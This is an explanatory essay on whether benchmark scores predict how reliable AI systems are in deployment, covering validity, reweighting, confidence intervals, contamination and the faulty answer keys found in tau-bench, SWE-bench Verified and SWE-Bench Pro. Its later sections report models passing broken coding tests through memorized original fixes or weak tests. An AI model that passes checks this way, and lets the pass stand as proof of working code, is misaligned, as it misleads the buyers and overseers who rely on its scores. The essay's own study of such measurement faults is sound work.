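# Whether benchmark accuracy predicts how reliable an AI system is in deployment, and what correcting and reweighting the score changes

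## What a benchmark score is and what deployment asks of it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of test items with rules for scoring the answers and combining the scores. A developer runs a system on the items and reports a single number, the headline score, which is usually the percentage of items the system got right. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to performance tests for computer hardware, which helped buyers choose among a growing range of machines. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency brought benchmarking to speech recognition in 1987. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the "deep learning revolution" from that result.

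Developers, buyers and regulators now cite benchmark scores to argue that a system is fit for a clinic, a codebase or a help desk. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act also names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Anyone who relies on a score in these ways is using a system's answers to a fixed list of items to predict how it will behave with real users, whose requests nobody has listed in advance.

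### The parts of a score

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant to answer its customers and tests two candidates on ten questions, six about deliveries and four about refunds. These questions are the items. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. The grader can be an answer key, a human, another large language model (an "LLM judge") or, for computer code, unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Each item has a weight, which sets how much it counts, and the headline score is the weighted average of the marks. Most benchmarks give every item the same weight.

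| | Items | System A passes | System B passes | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 6 | 6 | 3 | 30% |
| Refunds | 4 | 1 | 3 | 70% |
| Score with equal weights | | 70% | 60% | |
| Score with real shares as weights | | 47.5% | 67.5% | |

With equal weights, A leads by ten points. But in the retailer's records, seven customers in ten ask about refunds. The share of each kind of case in actual use is called the deployment mix. With the deployment mix as weights, A drops to 47.5% (0.3 × 6/6 + 0.7 × 1/4) and B rises to 67.5% (0.3 × 3/6 + 0.7 × 3/4), though neither system's answers have changed. The new weights changed the level (the absolute value of each score) and reversed the order (how the scores rank the systems).

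The marks may also be wrong. Suppose a trusted employee rereads A's ten answers and also finds seven correct, but not the same seven as the grader. The grader had passed a delivery answer that contained a false date and failed a sound refund answer because of its wording. The grader's sensitivity, the share of truly correct answers that it passes, is six out of seven. Its specificity, the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails, is two out of three. The two mistakes cancel in the plain average, so the 70% is right by luck. They don't cancel under the deployment mix, where refunds count for more, and A's score is 60% on the employee's marks instead of 47.5%. Correcting a score for known grader error is a separate statistical problem, as is getting from accuracy on these ten questions (benchmark accuracy) to accuracy on the wider population of questions like them (generalized accuracy).

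Even a perfectly measured accuracy score would leave out much of what the retailer needs to know. A system that answers 70% of questions correctly may fail on the same ones every time, in which case staff can learn to take those over, or on different ones each day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs (consistency), whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change (robustness), whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how severe the consequences of its failures are (safety). Average accuracy measures none of these. It also isn't a field outcome, meaning something that people measure in real use, such as treatment failures, code that maintainers merge, or refunds that a shop paid by mistake.

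### What a score can be evidence for

In psychology and educational testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Salaudeen and colleagues take the view that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. In their example, a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One might conclude that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning. The evidence is the same, but the second conclusion requires a much larger inference. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same framework, reduces the check to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

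Three kinds of validity matter most for a deployment argument. The first, content validity, concerns coverage. If the retailer claims that "the assistant can handle our customers' questions", the ten items need to span the kinds of question customers ask, so a set with no warranty questions lacks content validity.

Construct validity concerns abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call constructs. The claim "This model reasons about mathematics like an expert" is about a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues object that olympiad problems reveal little about common sense, adaptability and metacognition, which human reasoning also includes. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, while users care whether a system can do mathematics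 and hardly care about its score on a particular test.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a field outcome. "A system that scores 70% here will settle about 70% of our refund queries next quarter" is a predictive claim, and the retailer can check it only by waiting for next quarter or by comparing earlier scores with results from earlier quarters. The other two kinds of validity give reasons to expect a good forecast when no field data exist yet. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the correlation between a system's rank on the cases used to choose it and its rank on cases held back, and argues that rankings of AI agents by average score do not carry over to unfamiliar settings. Because this definition covers only rank order, a benchmark could satisfy it perfectly and still misstate each agent's failure rate by thirty points.

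*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that builders rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes those benchmarks supposedly represent. The largest survey of what builders do provide is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It started with 46,114 articles, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task used to measure it, the metric used to score the task, and the claims its makers drew. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task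 is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. The reviewers illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on the exam would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

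About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, counting even those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer, 31.2%, compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are less precise than their decimals imply, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers often quote.

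### Guiding development and certifying readiness

People who work with benchmarks seem to have adjusted to this by trusting how benchmarks rank models more than the scores themselves. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in September 2024, including academics, engineers, policy researchers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as meaningful in absolute terms. A bad score was more likely to rule out a model than a good score was to get it approved, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow".

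They differed on whether being better is enough. It was enough in research, where one team lead said a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark "won't get published", but not in product or policy work. A software developer had never seen anyone decide a launch on a benchmark, and a research scientist who builds safety tests for a company grew "very nervous" when colleagues tried to. A policy researcher said that society's response to AI has to be based on absolute capabilities, which are much harder to measure than relative ones.

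One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people. If that is right, even ranking systems by score is more reliable among versions of one system than among systems from different makers. The interviewees with the most faith in benchmarks worked in areas where the test most closely resembled use, such as speech recognition, where the usual metric, the share of words the system gets wrong, is close to what a user cares about. The nineteen interviewees were all in the United States, and some were recruited through one another, so the interviews show how practitioners reason when a decision depends on a score but not how common these attitudes are.

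Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate* (2026), builds on these interviews to explain why the dispute over benchmarks seems endless. A policy researcher objects that a score on a test such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge, certifies almost nothing about fitness for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher replies that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they have different uses in mind. A team improving a model needs a compass, a number that points in the right direction even if its absolute value is off. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system to patients or customers needs a certificate, which requires the absolute value to be meaningful. Since Michael Scriven's work of 1967, evaluation theorists have called these uses formative evaluation, which serves to improve a thing, and summative evaluation, which judges whether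 it works. Problems arise when someone uses a formative score to make a summative judgment without the extra evidence that judgment requires.

The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A team that misreads a benchmark used as a compass loses a training cycle. When a bad certificate lets an unready system through, it usually harms people who had no part in the measurement. A company can reduce that risk with a pilot, but a regulator often has to set its standard in advance, and developers then optimise against it. Certificates exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, but Koyejo sees no general one for open-ended AI systems.

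Some deployment decisions require only the order of the systems. A retailer that has already decided to buy one of two assistants needs to know only which is better, provided the order holds among its own customers. If it is still deciding whether to offer them an assistant at all, it needs the level of accuracy.

### The ImageNet re-test

Koyejo's main evidence that models can keep their ranking when their accuracy changes is an experiment on image classifiers from before the era of large language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. Researchers had been tuning models against the old test sets for almost ten years, which raised the fear that the models had adapted to those particular images. For ImageNet, the team collected pictures from a similar period from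 the original source, the photo-hosting site Flickr, gave paid crowdworkers nearly the same instructions as the original project had, and selected 10,000 new images.

Every model did worse. On ImageNet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 15. The order hardly moved. The top ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped from first place to third, while AlexNet, the 2012 winner, went from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line describes the relation well:

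new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

For a model that scored 78.3% on the old test, the line predicts 66.7% on the new one, and the model actually scored 67.0%. The line's slope is slightly above 1, so each extra point on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. It would have brought less than a point if later models had owed their gains to familiarity with the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

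Accuracy depended heavily on how the test images were chosen. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who picked it as showing the object in its label, and built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when the images had the highest selection frequencies, but 11.8 points lower when their frequencies matched the original's.

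*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that even this matching was flawed. With as few as ten workers judging an image, some hard images looked easy by chance. After measuring again with 40 workers per image and correcting for the bias, the team could account for all but about 3.6 of the 11.7 points. Most of the drop therefore came from a test that was harder than its makers intended. This makes the classifiers look better, but it makes the accuracy level look like a worse guide for a buyer, because careful researchers trying to reproduce a test had shifted it by several points without noticing.

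Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model, meant only as an illustration, of how the order could hold while the level moves. Each classifier *j* has a single skill *s*ⱼ and each image a single difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The accuracy of classifier *j* is then

accuracyⱼ = Φ( (*s*ⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1. A harder test has a larger μ, and every accuracy falls. But μ and σ are the same for all classifiers, so the one with more skill stays in front. The guarantee lasts only as long as one number can describe each system's skill. It could not describe the retailer's two assistants, one of which was better at deliveries and the other at refunds, and there a change in the mix was enough to turn the ranking round.

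The re-test covers one kind of disturbance, new items for the same task from the same source, but not a change of task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained and tested 19 ImageNet models on six collections of images that specialists had assembled for practical purposes, such as grading eye disease or identifying animals in camera traps. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, an extra point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of 0.05 points or less on four of the six. At least for eye disease, the task was still hard enough to separate good models from better ones. The winning entry in the eye-disease competition reached 0.936 on its agreement scale, while two of the paper's improved models scored 0.896 and 0.890, with the larger network scoring lower.

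Unequal preparation can also distort how models rank. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that evaluators neither know nor control what web text each language model trained on. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K. With equal training compute, models from after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both gaps vanished when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on material resembling the tests. The newer models' lead therefore came largely from training on the kind of task in the test, which is a real advantage only when the deployed work resembles the test.

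Some benchmarks can barely rank the best models any more. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its best models score close to the highest score anyone has reached and differ by no more than statistical noise. It classifies nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks as saturated. That share depends on the noise estimate. Under one alternative assumption, more than four fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different one of five saturation bands, although their order from most to least saturated barely changed. The retailer's test also can't reliably separate A from B. It has only ten items, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points, which is more than A's whole lead over B.

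Anyone judging a deployment argument that rests on a benchmark score therefore has to ask both whether the score ranks systems in the order they will perform in the field and whether its level shows how often a system will fail there. A good answer to one question does not settle the other.

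## Stating the deployment claim and sampling cases that bear on it

A retailer deciding whether to offer customers an assistant needs a prediction that its own records could contradict. "It scores 90%" is not such a prediction, because nothing that happens in the shop could prove it wrong. A testable claim has to specify the system, the users, the cases, what counts as a failure, and the highest failure rate the shop can accept. It might be: "With the model version and instructions we tested, the assistant will answer questions about deliveries and refunds that customers type on our website, and in any month fewer than 5% of its answers will contain a false statement or promise a refund we don't owe."

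Each of these details can change the number. One detail of the system is its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a made-up true-or-false test in which a model with an expected score of 67% at a temperature of one scores 75% at a temperature of zero, so a score from one setting doesn't describe a product that runs at another. The unit of failure can matter even more. If a conversation contains five answers and errors occur independently, a 5% failure rate per answer means that 23% of conversations contain at least one failure.

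The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, AI 800-2, that covers part of this. According to the government contracting news site ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to state the intended use and the capability or construct they are measuring. Neither of these gives an acceptable failure rate, so the buyer still has to supply one. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, arguing that accuracy is necessary but insufficient.

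AI 800-2 is voluntary and still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31, but NIST seems not to have published a final version by early December. Even so, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, listed it in July among sources of advice on testing AI agents.

### How many failures are too many

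The acceptable failure rate follows from what successes and failures are worth. Suppose each success brings a benefit *b*, each failure costs *c*, and the system fails at a rate *p*. The average gain per case is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

This is positive only when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If a good answer saves the retailer $1 of staff time and a bad one costs $19 in repairs and lost goodwill, the threshold error rate is 1/20, or 5%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time then loses an average of $1 per question (0.90 × $1 − 0.10 × $19), and a rival that is right 85% of the time loses $2. A retailer could rely on a benchmark that ranks the two correctly and still buy a product that it should not deploy.

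The threshold falls as failures become more expensive, from 20% when a failure costs four times what a success brings to 1% when it costs 99 times as much. It also depends on the alternative to the assistant. The formula compares the assistant with doing nothing, or treats *b* and *c* as changes from present practice. If the assistant would replace staff who already produce a net value *v* per question, the threshold drops to (*b* − *v*)/(*b* + *c*). With *v* at 50 cents, the retailer's threshold would be 2.5%.

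A single average for *c* can hide rare, expensive failures. Suppose 99 of every 100 bad answers cost $9 each and the other costs $1,009. The average is still $19 and the threshold is still 5%, but the rare failure accounts for more than half of the total cost. A test of 200 questions on which the assistant fails 20 will probably not include such a failure, and measuring failures that rare takes much larger samples. The formula also assumes that gains elsewhere can make up for any loss, which is false for a failure that would close the business. The retailer's *c* also leaves out what customers lose. A regulator would include those losses and so arrive at a lower threshold than the retailer.

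### What 180 right answers out of 200 establish

Suppose the assistant answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly. Its observed failure rate, 10%, is twice the threshold, but another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. Whether that variation matters depends on which kind of accuracy the retailer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions like them. The retailer's claim is about generalized accuracy because its customers won't send these exact 200 questions.

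Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large unseen population of questions. For right-or-wrong marks and unrelated questions, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is then √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Here that gives

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = √0.00045 ≈ 0.0212

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.0212 ≈ 0.858 to 0.942

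Intervals computed this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The assistant's failure rate therefore plausibly lies between 5.8% and 14.2%, entirely above 5%. If the questions resemble a random sample of what customers ask, the retailer should reject the claim.

This formula is unreliable for small tests. In *Position* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When a system answers every question correctly, the interval has zero width, which would mean that 20 correct answers out of 20 proved the system never makes mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that works well near 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval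 runs from 84% to 100%. For the retailer's 180 out of 200, it runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, so the conclusion doesn't change. The assistant could miss at most three of the 200 questions for the whole Wilson interval for its failure rate to fall below 5%.

### Asking the same questions again

A score varies with which questions the test happens to contain and with how the system happens to answer each question on a given run. Miller shows that the variances from these two sources add. Repeating every question *K* times and averaging the marks divides the second variance by *K* and does not change the first.

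Suppose the retailer's assistant always gets 160 of the 200 questions right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its expected accuracy is 90%. Per question, the variance from answering is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and the variance from the choice of questions is 0.04. These add up to 0.09, which matches the 0.90 × 0.10 in the calculation above. The interval for generalized accuracy has to allow for both sources of variance, while the interval for benchmark accuracy has to allow only for the variance from answering, because the questions are fixed.

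| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy, 95% interval | Generalized accuracy, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 3.1 points | ± 4.2 points |
| 10 | ± 1.0 | ± 2.9 |
| Unlimited | ± 0 | ± 2.8 |

Ten runs provide most of the available gain. After that, only new questions will narrow the estimate of how the assistant would do on its customers' questions. Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation, because this changes the system under test and can increase the differences between questions.

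Keller and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the accuracy of 22 large language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, presents the accuracy estimates for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracies for each model but intervals of different widths. The usual calculation, which treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed the intervals, and a generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further.

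In its simplest form, such a model assumes that the probability *p* of a right answer depends on the system's ability *a* and on how easy the question is, *u*:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *u*

The easiness values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A system with *a* = 2.2 gets an average question right 90% of the time, and a question one unit harder 77% of the time. Software estimates each system's ability and the spread of the easiness values, and averaging *p* over that spread gives the generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. This simple version assumes that a single number describes a system's skill, as does the model that Recht and colleagues sketched for image classifiers. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

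The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' accuracy varied more between table problems, but they were more consistent when given the same problem repeatedly. A deployer could therefore learn which table problems not to give them. On the logic task, a correct answer is weaker evidence that a model will answer the same question correctly again.

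Some pairs of models in the NIST study differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model did better on the benchmark's questions, but there wasn't enough evidence that it would do better on similar ones. It is still usually easier to establish which of two systems is better than how good either one is. Two systems tend to get the same questions wrong, so Miller recommends analysing the difference between their marks question by question. Suppose a second assistant scores 85% on the retailer's 200 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the first assistant leads by 5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 11.5. If the assistants' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the paired analysis narrows that interval to between 0.4 and 9.6. The retailer can then be fairly confident which assistant is better, although its estimate of each one's accuracy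 still has a margin of error of at least four points.

### Hard, related and familiar questions

All these intervals allow only for the luck of the draw. They give no protection against a biased way of drawing.

Test makers like hard questions because they keep a benchmark from saturating. Suppose 80% of customers' questions are routine and an AI assistant gets 99% of those right, while the other 20% are hard and it gets 79% of those right. In use, it will be right 95% of the time. A test made only of hard questions would show a failure rate of 21% instead of 5%, and adding more of them would only make that wrong estimate more precise. If the test includes both kinds of question, someone who knows their real proportions can reweight the results. Filtering can also distort how assistants rank. If a test maker keeps only the questions that assistant A got wrong, A's recorded score on them is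 zero, while an equally good assistant that makes different mistakes could score 90%.

People are poor judges of which questions are hard for a model. In NIST's data, the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

Related questions make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the retailer's 200 questions came from 40 customers who asked five each, and an assistant that misunderstands a customer's situation tends to get several of that customer's questions wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard correction from survey research that multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between marks within a group. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 200 questions then carry about as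 much information as 67 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to 82.8% to 97.2%. The failure rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 17.2%, so the assistant may meet the retailer's 5% threshold, which the narrower interval had ruled out.

Real benchmarks show effects of this size. Miller recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and found them three times as large after accounting for the grouping. They were 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, but only 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. A mixed model can also account for grouping by giving each group its own random effect, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this assumes questions are equally related in every group, which may not be true.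 The usual correction tends to underestimate the standard error with fewer than about 50 groups, so forty customers would be slightly too few for it.

Test items, or close copies of them, may also appear in a model's training data, in which case researchers call the test contaminated. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained both a good part of the wording and the correct answer. A model could therefore have been trained on these questions, but the search does not show that any model was.

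So Reddy M and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions and tested six models, since overtaken by newer ones, on both versions. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the reworded questions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost between 13 and 14 points, while GPT-4o gained 9 and rose from fourth to second. If these changes reflect memorization of the original questions, contamination can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. But the evidence is weak, because with 100 questions each score has a standard error of four to five points, and GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which may have favored it. Another of the six, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That looks more like a scoring fault than a measure of what the model knew.

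The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers and domain experts can contribute datasets and receive a comparison of leading models in return. A retailer can likewise keep its test questions from vendors.

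Keeping test questions secret does not remove the effect of training aimed at the test. Memorising particular questions helps a model only on those questions, but practising multiple-choice science questions helps it on all questions of that kind, including hidden ones. This raises the model's generalized accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the retailer's customers don't ask questions in that form. Giving every model the same extra practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, can correct the models' ranking. However, the scores then come from specially trained models that nobody will deploy, so they don't show how accurate a deployed model is.

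### Work that benchmarks leave out

Many deployment claims concern work that public benchmarks barely cover. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched test items from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The items were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital. Yet management accounted for only 1.4% of the items, and legal work for 0.3%. They suspect that benchmark makers favour work that is easy to describe in an instruction and to check.

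Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, released in October 2026, applies a similar method to individual tasks. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match their prompts to O*NET tasks. A task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, 21 of the 51 in office and administrative work, which includes customer service, and only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

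Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. It left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered, capped the number for each job family, and required most of the others to have public items. Mercor says that any incomplete list will understate coverage. A language model estimated the hours, which include manual work that no chat assistant would take on. Wang and colleagues put coverage at 56.5%, but they count a category of work as covered once a single test item falls into it. Both studies find the same imbalance, which is better supported than either total.

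Coverage of this kind also gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. If a system gets all five prompts for a task right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on that task runs from 57% to 100%.

The catalogue itself has gaps. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from O*NET. A test built from official job descriptions would miss these tasks, however carefully its makers sampled. The retailer's own message archive is a better source. A random draw of 200 past questions, with no more than one per customer, would come close to meeting the interval formula's assumptions. But those questions were written to human staff, and customers may ask an assistant different things.

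## Checking that the grader and the scoring code work

A random draw of past questions gives the retailer a test that resembles its customers' requests, but the marking can still go wrong. The answer key may be wrong, the tests may reject good work or accept bad work, or the code that runs the grader and stores its marks may fail without warning. The score looks ordinary in each case, so a buyer can't detect these faults from the score alone.

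### Wrong answers in the key

The benchmark τ-bench ("tau-bench") is close to the retailer's problem. It tests customer-service agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In its airline tasks, a language model plays a customer and the agent looks up and changes bookings in a database. The grader compares the final database with the one a reference solution would leave. In some tasks it also checks that the agent gave the customer a particular figure.

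*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a faulty case from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining flights cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The agent also made every expected change to the database. But the answer key required the figure 1628, which included the cost of reservations the customer had just asked to cancel, so an agent had to quote the wrong total to pass, and the grader failed this one.

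Such errors were common. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many agents on shared benchmarks, now also reports scores on the other 26. HAL's *Benchmark* page for this reduced set describes the faults in the 24 excluded tasks. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required actions that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible flight. Some tasks were ambiguous, or impossible because the dates had passed.

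Scores rose sharply on the clean tasks. The 13 agents on HAL's *Benchmark* page for the full set average 44%, and the 13 on the page for the clean set average 62%. HAL's page for *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a December 2025 model at a high reasoning setting, reports 51.6% accuracy on all 50 tasks, and the matching page for the clean tasks reports 67.7%. The model still fell from fifth to sixth place by accuracy because others gained more.

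The faulty tasks also made agents look overconfident. In HAL, each agent reports how confident it is that it succeeded. The calibration score compares this confidence with the agent's marks, and is 1 when the two match. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds 90% of the time. If the answer key wrongly fails a third of its successes, its recorded success rate is 60% and its calibration score drops from 1 to 0.7. GPT-5.2's calibration score rose from 0.68 on all the tasks to 0.81 on the clean ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that predictability improved for almost every agent, but finds no dependable change in consistency. The lack of change in consistency makes sense, because a wrong key can fail an agent on every run, which counts as consistent.

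The clean scores are better evidence, but they come from a small sample. With 26 tasks, a score of 67.7% has a standard error of up to nine points. Dropping faulty tasks instead of repairing them can also change the mix of tasks. If the faulty ones were mostly complicated cancellations, the clean set now has too few of those.

### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and asks for a code change, which hidden unit tests check. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems, selected from 1,699 candidates after three engineers had reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

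OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original programmers' solution that weren't in the problem description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so if a correct fix uses another name, the tests crash before checking what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs because the original programmers fixed all three at once.

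The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination, and each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. Overly strict tests therefore lowered every score and also favored models that had memorized the original code.

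OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that the recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, while a separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

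This audit found overly strict tests, prompts that omitted requirements or misled models, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 19.7% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably due to weak tests, and others to memorized solutions or lucky guesses.

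A buyer can't remove the bad tasks from the score, because OpenAI published no task-by-task labels for either audit. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset, as HAL provides for τ-bench. A project's maintainers might still reject code that passes sound tests.
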